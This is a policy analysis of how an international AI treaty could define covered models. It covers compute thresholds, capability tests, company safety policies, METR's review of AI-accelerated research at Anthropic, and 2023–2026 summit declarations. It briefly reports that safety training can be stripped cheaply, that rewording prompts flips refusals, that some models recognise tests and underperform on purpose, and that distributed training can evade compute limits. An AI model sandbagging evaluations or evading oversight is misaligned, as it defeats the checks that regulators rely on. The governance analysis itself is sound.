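Epoch AI lists 33 models that it thinks were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. It suspects another 22 fall below the threshold but cannot rule them out. Epoch counts each large training run once, however many versions the company releases. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the total must be higher by now. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months.

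Publicly available figures put only two or three models above 10^26 FLOP, the former US threshold. xAI's Grok 3 took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and its Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, which Epoch AI considers the largest known training run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may also exceed the threshold, but Epoch's estimate ranges from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2027 figure could range from 10 to 80 and the 2030 figure from 61 to 528, depending mainly on investment. For the EU threshold, GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028. The 33 models on Epoch's list are compatible with GovAI's forecast, but the two or three models above 10^26 are well short of the 10 or so that Epoch projected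 by 2026.

Part of that shortfall may come from secrecy. Epoch has no compute figure for any of the leading models of 2026, so some may exceed 10^26 FLOP without appearing in the count. Companies also had a reason to avoid larger training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 AI chips, when OpenAI had around 500,000. Such a run would probably have occupied half the company's chips for three months, and OpenAI needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

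Companies rarely publish enough to calculate training compute, so Epoch often estimates it from a model's test scores, based on the scores of models whose compute it knows. These estimates miss the true figure by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. The method also assumes that capability rises with compute, so its results cannot be used as evidence that it does.

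### Capable models below the EU threshold

Epoch AI's capability index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The table lists some of the published scores beside Epoch's compute estimates.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
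| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | No estimate | 158 |

By these figures, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did about as well as Grok 4 with roughly 1 percent of the compute. The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers GPT-4 but not four models in the table that each score at least about 15 points higher than GPT-4.

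Epoch AI rates its compute estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3 for R1 and gpt-oss-120b, 10 for Kimi K2.5, and 30 for Grok 4 and GPT-5. Even R1 could therefore be slightly above 10^25. Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 could have used the same amount of compute, but only if the estimate for Grok 4 is more than 8 times too high and the one for Kimi K2.5 is at least about 3 times too low. The scores also have margins of error of several points.

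In September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported that a base model using 8 or 16 billion parameters per token performed on a par, in DeepSeek's own tests, with the base model of the company's earlier V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). DeepSeek credits better selection of training data for part of the gain. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens, so V4-Pro would cross the EU threshold at about 34 trillion training tokens, and V4.1-Flash, at 16 billion parameters, at about 104 trillion. Meta used under 16 trillion for its largest Llama 3.1 model, so V4.1-Flash is very likely below the threshold.

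Moonshot released another model in July 2026 that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Axios did not report the model's training compute. Epoch finds that the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months over 2026.

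Even a four-month lag suggests that compute matters. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that compute remains the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and that developers with a tenth of the leaders' total compute probably cannot make up the whole difference. A compute threshold may therefore still identify the leading models, but it is much worse at identifying the models just behind them.

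### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic progress is usually measured by how much less training compute developers need each year to reach a fixed level of capability. Despite the name, better data may account for most of this progress. In February 2026, a newsletter from Epoch AI gave a best guess that the compute needed falls tenfold each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

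Other estimates differ widely. In 2024, Ho and colleagues put the rate at threefold a year, using pre-training data up to 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used newer models and estimated 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how the results were averaged. It forecast about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 200-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated threefold, but from the falling price of running models, which reflects a different kind of efficiency.

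Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it takes 10^26 / r^t. It reaches 10^25 when r^t = 10, so

t = 1 / log10(r)

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a 10^26 capability to need only 10^25 |
|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch's range) | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch's best guess) | 1 year |
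| 20-fold (MIRI's expectation) | 9 months |
| 50-fold (high end of Epoch's range) | 7 months |

The range is wide because the data are poor. One method is to pick a capability level and record each new model that reaches it with less compute than any before. With so few models, a single release can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with several times less compute, a pace that would mean a more than 200-million-fold improvement over a year. Statistical models avoid such extreme figures, but some rely on the assumption that all companies have equally good methods at any given moment. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make one well-known estimate as much as nine times too high. Developers also tune models for popular benchmarks, so real abilities may improve more slowly than scores.

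Experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Epoch describes, give another reason to doubt the fastest rates. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If much of the progress comes from a few changes like this one, whose benefits grow with scale, developers with little compute gain less from it, and a threshold would go out of date more slowly than the headline rates imply. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, one ten-millionth of the EU threshold, and did not test gains from better data.

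### Reinforcement learning, inference and distillation

Reinforcement learning after pre-training has raised what a given amount of compute can achieve. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the top score on Epoch's index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. By one estimate in Epoch's February newsletter, early reasoning models were about ten times as efficient on some science and mathematics benchmarks. The EU's rules count compute used for reinforcement learning, so a developer who does enough of it will cross the threshold. Nobody outside the companies has good data on how much compute they use for it.

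A threshold on training compute doesn't count inference compute, which is the computation used to run a finished model. A user can let a model reason for longer, or run it many times on one problem and keep the best answer. Ansari suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that spends more on each answer, though these figures are illustrative, not measured. The threshold also treats a model the same whether a student runs it on one problem or a government runs thousands of copies for weeks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

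*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds a qualification in favor of compute limits. If a model becomes dangerous only with a great deal of inference, its user needs a large cluster, and a treaty that monitors large clusters for training could monitor them for inference too. This would not work for a model that is dangerous with ordinary use, because running a frontier model takes only a few chips, while training one may take 10,000 to 100,000.

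Distillation saves compute by reusing what a larger model has learned. DeepSeek trained several small models on the output of R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time. R1 answered 71.5 percent of questions correctly on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model scored 62.1 percent, the 7-billion one 49.1 and the 1.5-billion one 33.8. On easier mathematics problems, the smallest model scored 83.9 percent, against R1's 97.3. Epoch's April newsletter concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, and by more for a narrow skill, which is a worry if that skill is dangerous.

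Distillation takes little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and Epoch cites an estimate that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's output. Under a treaty, a company that trains a large model could be above the threshold while a company in another country that distils it stays below. But distillation mostly helps developers catch up. They can't copy a more capable model until someone trains one, and a leading company can keep its best model private.

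Training spread over many sites creates a different problem, because the amount of compute stays the same but becomes harder to see. If a developer split a run of 10^26 FLOP equally among 20 sites, each site would perform 5 × 10^24. The model would be over the EU threshold, but an inspector at any one site would see a run at half of it. Barnett lists distributed training among the main ways a developer could evade a limit, but says it depends on better techniques. Possible responses include capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size limit for them and searching for suspicious data traffic between them. Each would make a treaty more intrusive, and small facilities are hard to detect in any case.

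### Hooker's critique and the filter reply

Sara Hooker criticised compute thresholds in mid-2024, a few months before the first reasoning models appeared. In Ansari's summary, Hooker held that more training compute does not reliably mean more risk, that the relationship changes over time, and that thresholds do not account for capabilities people can add or draw out after training. Later evidence supports all three points fairly well. GPT-4 is above the EU threshold but far weaker than several models under the threshold, and the index began to climb faster once companies trained models to use more inference.

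Ansari now calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". This is fair in the sense that nobody can infer a model's abilities from its training compute alone, but compute still matters, since the companies with the most of it still lead. Ansari proposes governing inference as well, and 15 of the 20 methods in the paper use technology that commercial providers already have in production. But Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. That is a serious weakness for a treaty, because the party under suspicion will often be a state.

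Barnett, who works at MIRI, accepts most of the same facts but draws a more urgent conclusion. The paper describes a treaty that would prohibit training above a compute threshold, and classifies algorithmic progress and inference scaling as almost impossible to reverse. On this view, governments that might want such a limit later should track AI chips now, while most of the chips are in a few large data centres. Compute limits would be useless if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

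Defenders of thresholds can reply that they only wanted a first filter. Heim and Koessler said so in 2024, and Ansari agrees that compute remains useful for that purpose. Examining GPT-4 unnecessarily does little harm. This defense is weaker for models that the filter misses, since a compute threshold of 10^25 alone would have left R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 unexamined.

Adding other criteria can fix some of this, depending on how drafters combine them. A treaty that applies to models above 10^25 FLOP *or* above some score on agreed benchmarks would cover a model like Kimi K2.5. Requiring both would exempt GPT-4 but still miss Kimi. The "or" version is safer, but it loses part of compute's appeal, because a developer below the compute threshold would no longer know before training whether the treaty applied. Drafters could also use the number of users or the developer's total spending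 on compute. These are easier to know in advance, but they reflect the company's reach and resources more than the model's abilities.

All these criteria rely on honest reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU and US thresholds depended on numbers that companies reported themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

### One number for two purposes

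Proposals to revise compute thresholds go in opposite directions. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. Barnett says governments must lower a treaty's threshold if developers become able to train catastrophically dangerous models below it. Both proposals can be right because the thresholds are meant to serve different purposes.

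A threshold meant to identify the current leaders has to rise over time. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so any fixed threshold eventually covers models far behind the leaders. Epoch's database defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when they came out, so its cut-off rises automatically as companies train larger models.

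A threshold meant to keep models below an absolute level of danger, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen, has to fall over time because developers can reach a given capability with less compute each year. The table shows how two thresholds that start at 10^26 would have to change.

| Years from now | To keep pace with the leaders (5-fold growth) | To hold capability fixed (10-fold yearly fall) | Same, for falls of 2-fold to 50-fold |
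|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^22 |

At Epoch's central estimate, the threshold needed to find the leaders and the threshold needed to contain the original danger move apart by a factor of 50 a year. At the slowest rate in its range, the factor is 10. If a treaty kept its threshold at 10^26 for two years, it would be 25 times too low for finding the leaders and, on the central estimate, 100 times too high for containing the original danger. A compromise would serve neither purpose, and the uncertainty about the rate hardly affects this conclusion.

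Raising the threshold releases models from the treaty that are no less dangerous than before, while lowering it brings in smaller developers. Epoch knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $700,000, which many university groups and start-ups could afford. The argument that anyone who can pay for the compute can also pay to comply would no longer hold.

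Two things could slow the fall. Society may get better at defending itself, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and could tolerate a capability that was once too dangerous. Governments could also restrict research that makes training more efficient, as Barnett's plan would. A ban on very large runs might have some of that effect by itself, if Gundlach's results hold at larger scales and many improvements help only at those scales. Research restrictions would be hard to verify, though, because inspectors would have to find out what scientists were working on as well as how they were using their chips.

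A treaty that needs both functions could use two separate triggers. To identify the leaders, it could require reports on, say, the ten largest training runs of each year, which needs no fixed threshold but requires every party to disclose its compute figures. To limit danger, it would need a compute threshold that some body lowers over time. That body would have to test what models trained with different amounts of compute can do, because it could not work out the right threshold from compute data alone.

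## Capability tests as a treaty trigger

If a treaty body has to test models anyway, the treaty could use the test result as the trigger for its duties. Those duties would then apply to any model with the dangerous ability, however cheap it was to train. AI companies already work roughly this way under their own safety policies, but they have found it much easier to describe a dangerous ability than to establish whether a model has it.

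### How a capability trigger would work

Governments that want to restrict models that could help an amateur make a biological weapon first have to define that ability, including whom the model helps and what its help is compared with. "Knows dangerous biology" would cover any model that has learned from a biology textbook. A workable clause might cover a model that enables people with a science degree to produce a listed virus when they could not do so with the internet alone. The clause would also have to specify the internet as of a certain date, because the internet now includes a great deal of AI.

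The governments then need a set of tasks for testing models. Having volunteers make smallpox would be too dangerous, so testers use substitutes. They can ask the model written questions about laboratory problems, have it plan an experiment, or watch people use it while working with harmless material in a real laboratory. Laboratory work takes months, compared with hours for written questions, but it is closer to what the treaty is about.

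The pass mark is a political choice, since somebody has to decide how much extra danger is tolerable. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority set the acceptable failure rate and that technicians then measure whether a system meets it. Aviation works this way, with a limit of one failure per billion hours for critical functions such as flight control. Levy and Perl found no major AI framework that puts a number on acceptable risk. Their division of labour would suit a treaty, but their measuring tools would not suit a weapons test. The tools estimate how often a system fails when its inputs vary at random, while a weapons test has to measure what a determined person can get the system to do.

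Testers also have to decide how much help to give the model, such as web search, specialist software or repeated attempts at a problem. If a model solves a task in 5 percent of independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 40 percent in 10 attempts and 92 percent in 50. A pass mark therefore means little unless the treaty fixes the number of attempts.

Another choice is whether to test a model with its safeguards on. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200. They conclude that testing a published model reveals little about modified copies. If anyone can download a model, testers should examine it without its safeguards.

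Toh and Jain describe three options for who decides which models count as frontier AI. Developers can classify their own models, which is fast, but no one checks their work. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carries authority but is slow and coarse. The third option, which Toh and Jain prefer, is an independent evaluation body. Independence matters more here than in most product testing because a high score brings new duties, so developers benefit from scoring low.

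Finally, the treaty has to specify what happens when a model passes the test. It might require stronger protection against theft, limit who can use the model, or forbid its release. Heavier consequences will make the parties argue more about every earlier choice.

### Thresholds in company policies

The leading American developers have set their own thresholds, which trigger stronger security and controls on use. The table paraphrases the main ones in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

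| Company | Biological and chemical weapons | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. Higher: replaces the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or AI's contribution doubles the pace of progress |
| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without people | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates research, or delivers a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
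| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Speeds up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate, or fully automates a research team's work |

These thresholds cover similar dangers but might not apply to the same models. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's higher weapons threshold uses a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic also has a threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage with catastrophic results. An international agreement could borrow from these texts, but it would have to pick one baseline.

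Anthropic's higher weapons threshold is unusually detailed. A model crosses it by enabling a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes to design and use a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19. The threshold applies only if the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed this threshold. The company already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower one.

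No test can directly measure whether a model has crossed the higher threshold, because nobody can ethically give a model to a weapons team and observe the result. Anthropic has to infer this from partial tests and expert opinion. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In a treaty, the threshold would therefore be closer to a functional description that experts apply than to a test with a pass mark.

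### The threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's research threshold shows how hard even a numerical standard can be to apply. One way for the company to meet it is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice both the rate it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before such help. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

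The policy includes an example of what "double" means. Suppose that in a normal year training compute grows 3-fold and better algorithms make each unit of compute 3 times as effective, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If compute still grows only 3-fold, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

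To triple algorithmic progress, researchers would have to speed up by more than three times, because they also need compute for experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally. In that model, tripling progress takes about nine times as much labour, or roughly ten times after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

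This matters for drafting because the threshold in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy could be read as referring either to the pace of progress or to researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) explains that in April it settled on the pace of progress. On Cotra's rough figures, a company whose researchers had become twice as productive would have met the threshold if it referred to productivity, but would have been about a factor of five short if it referred to the pace of progress.

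In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

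METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, saw the private version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

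METR's review was part of a larger study published the same day. METR spent 11 weeks examining how fast Anthropic was improving its models, using internal performance data, staffing figures, surveys and about 15 interviews. The study's central estimate was about twice the previous pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

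On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. A document dated the day before said that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the document concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's research as a whole. But a treaty that applied only to listed models would have no obvious way to cover a company whose progress was accelerating.

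Anthropic and METR were close on the size of the acceleration but further apart on when it might have crossed the line and how to describe it. The case for acting on forecasts is that benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof will be late. The drawback is that outsiders cannot easily check a forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, to keep it from helping competitors. A foreign government would probably see less than METR did. A treaty could let a forecast alone trigger a duty but require more evidence to avoid one.

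The consequences were also mild compared with those a treaty might impose. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and search the logs for problems, pursue ambitious security research, and publish reports for outside review. The policy does not require it to stop training. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company says missing its published safety goals would "reflect poorly" on it. If crossing the threshold of 2 had meant halting research, Anthropic would have had a much stronger reason to argue that 1.97 fell short of it.

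### Written questions and laboratory work

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues report the kind of laboratory test that a treaty might use. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic material. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. In the AI group, 5.2 percent (about four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent (about five people) in the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

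The AI group still had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62.

AI models of that period already did well on written biology tests. A treaty that used such tests as its final trigger would have classed these models as dangerous, although they gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory. Written tests miss many of the problems that stop beginners, such as contaminated cells, clumsy technique or not knowing which mistake to ask about. The tests are easier to defend as a first filter, because a model that cannot answer basic questions about a procedure is unlikely to guide anyone through it. The trial is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable.

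Even a laboratory trial may not give a clear answer. Suppose the treaty covered any model that at least doubles a novice's success rate. The trial's estimate of a 1.4-fold increase is below that threshold, but the range around it includes 2, so the result would not settle whether the model was covered. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent would take about 430 people in each group, and this trial had fewer than 80. Negotiators would have to decide whether the treaty covers a model when the result is unclear. Large trials also take so long that newer models may be released before the results are available.

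### The EU's capability route

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, already lets regulators act on capability. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". A compute threshold is one way to identify these models, but the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

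Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used in training
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on benchmarks and evaluations, including its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users there have access
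- the number of registered end users

The list assigns no weights and sets no threshold for capability. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, and it can go to court. Review by the Commission and the courts makes a broad standard workable within the EU, much as it did for European competition law. Rival governments would have to create an authority they all trusted before they could copy this arrangement. The standard also compares models with the most advanced ones, so it can stop covering older models that are still dangerous.

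The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force in July, contains a more concrete capability rule. It bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems meant for that purpose and any system on the market that lacks adequate safeguards and whose capabilities or design make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. A regulator can check this by trying to produce the images. Testing whether a model can help with a pathogen is much harder, but a treaty could use the same structure, because a company can comply by adding safeguards without making its model less capable.

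### Objections to capability triggers

Capability tests become less useful as models improve, because once every leading model gets nearly full marks, the scores no longer separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached the research threshold it then used, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) also found that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

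Drafters can name the ability in the treaty and leave the choice of tests to a technical body. Testers can also use other evidence, as METR did with Anthropic's internal data, but that evidence has weaknesses too. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report's staff survey had a small sample and poorly framed questions. Internal data also requires far more access than a test does, and a government may refuse that access to a rival.

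Results depend heavily on the tester's effort, so two honest laboratories could reach opposite results. In a 2024 review of its first year of testing, Anthropic found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the wording of harmful requests made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time.

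A treaty can reduce this problem by specifying a minimum testing effort and giving successes more weight than failures. If one competent laboratory gets a model to perform the dangerous task under agreed conditions, the model has the ability, even if three other laboratories failed. Failures also deserve less weight because some models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform.

The objection about timing is harder to answer, because a developer can run the full test only on a trained model, and by then someone could steal it or the company could be using it internally. Testing partway through training helps if the pass mark leaves a margin for what the model will learn later. Anthropic's first safety policy called for a margin equivalent to a 6-fold increase in scale, but in 2024 the company said its methods did not let it predict with confidence whether a test left enough margin.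 Early tests can therefore give a warning but no guarantee. A compute threshold can at least identify in advance which developers must test, and the treaty can impose duties on internal use as well as release.

Secrecy is the largest obstacle to using capability tests between rival states. A realistic test of whether a model can help build a weapon could reveal how to build it, and a good hacking test might rely on software flaws that an intelligence agency wants to keep secret. Companies would also fear that foreign inspectors could steal their models.

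Governments have some experience of testing AI models together. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes led the first joint testing exercise of an international network of AI safety institutes. They tested Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on general knowledge, use of several languages and whether it invented facts missing from a document. The American and British institutes also jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI that year. Outside experts can work across borders too. For example, METR partners with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office.

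This experience shows that institutes can share methods and compare results. It is weaker evidence that rivals could do the same, because China did not belong to the network, and the joint exercise used harmless topics and a publicly downloadable model. In a more realistic arrangement for the United States and China, each country's institute might test its own companies' models under a common protocol, with foreign observers present for the parts that reveal no weapons information. Each government would still have to trust that the other had submitted its strongest models, including unreleased ones.

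## Descriptions in words in summit texts and political agreements

Governments could not agree on a numerical threshold or a test for advanced AI, but since 2023 they have signed statements that describe it in words. They usually do this by comparing models with one another or by stating what control people should keep over them. Almost none of these statements are binding, so nobody has had to rule on whether a particular model falls under them.

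### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023, which produced the Bletchley Declaration. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, counts 28 signatories, including the United States and China. They described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". They also included narrow systems that could cause harm, so a model that only designs proteins might qualify.

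The word "today's" is ambiguous. If it means November 2023, the standard is fixed at roughly the level of GPT-4. Cheap models passed that level long ago, so the description would now cover a very large number of them. If it means the date someone applies the text, the standard rises with each new leading model. The signatories never had to choose between these readings, because no duty depended on the choice.

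At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Their definition drops the word "today's" and the narrow systems, and covers general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. Each company promised to set its own thresholds at which risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below them.

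The Seoul wording stays current without amendment when a better model appears, but it has no rule for how close a model must be to the leader to count as a match. The top score on Epoch AI's capability index has lately risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, if a match means scoring within 5 points of the leader, a model that ties for first place on its release day stops qualifying after about four months. With a tolerance of 10 points, it qualifies for about eight and a half months. The best downloadable models trail the leader by about four months on average, which puts them almost exactly at the 5-point limit, and the scores themselves are uncertain by several points.

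A company could use this to stop applying its commitments to a model that is as dangerous as before, though the signatories may well not read the text so literally.

Unreleased models make the comparison even harder. If a company uses its best model only internally, outsiders cannot tell how capable a model must be to qualify as frontier. If only released models count, the description may not cover the strongest one.

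### "Frontier models" in the texts of 2026

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an appeal published by the President of Finland's office, on 21 September 2026. Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries signed it, along with the president of the European Commission. The 20 countries do not include the United States or China. The signatories want UN members to explore creating an institution that would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The appeal does not define frontier models or the thresholds.

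The only stated consequence of this capability trigger is a meeting. If the institution had existed in November, when Anthropic announced, based partly on forecasts, that it had met its own threshold for faster AI research, nobody could have told from the appeal's text whether a company's own threshold counts or whether a forecast is enough. But an unnecessary meeting would do little harm, and the institution could probably work out an answer through practice.

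Canada has proposed a similar body, an international Technology Stability Board. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that researchers and campaign groups have asked EU leaders to support it, while the EU pursues a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies agreed to the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published. In it, "developers of frontier models" commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also commit to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use.

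The signatories cite the Seoul commitments as groundwork but do not adopt the Seoul definition, or any other. This matters because the nine companies make different kinds of AI products. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly develop frontier models, while Black Forest Labs makes image generators and Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters. Under the Seoul definition, those last two probably have no frontier models and so none of the developers' duties. Under the Bletchley definition, they might have frontier models if somebody judged their products harmful enough. Either company could therefore sign in good faith, believing that the shutdown commitment applied to companies like OpenAI and not to itself.

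### Human control

Other leaders have said more about what they want people to keep than about the technology. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is so far a plan for a negotiation, with no agreed text and hence no definition. Burnham said he was worried about a point at which AI improves itself without human direction, which suggests something much narrower than AI in general.

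The G20 has used broader and more optimistic language. Its *AI Prosperity Compact* (September 2026) opens with AI's promise for productivity and factories. That same month, all the members, including China and Russia, endorsed non-binding principles that favour light regulation and discourage new regulatory agencies. Burnham will need those governments to accept a less comfortable subject.

The United States and China set a better precedent for this kind of wording in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not have to define AI, because the statement covers a particular decision, whatever software is involved.

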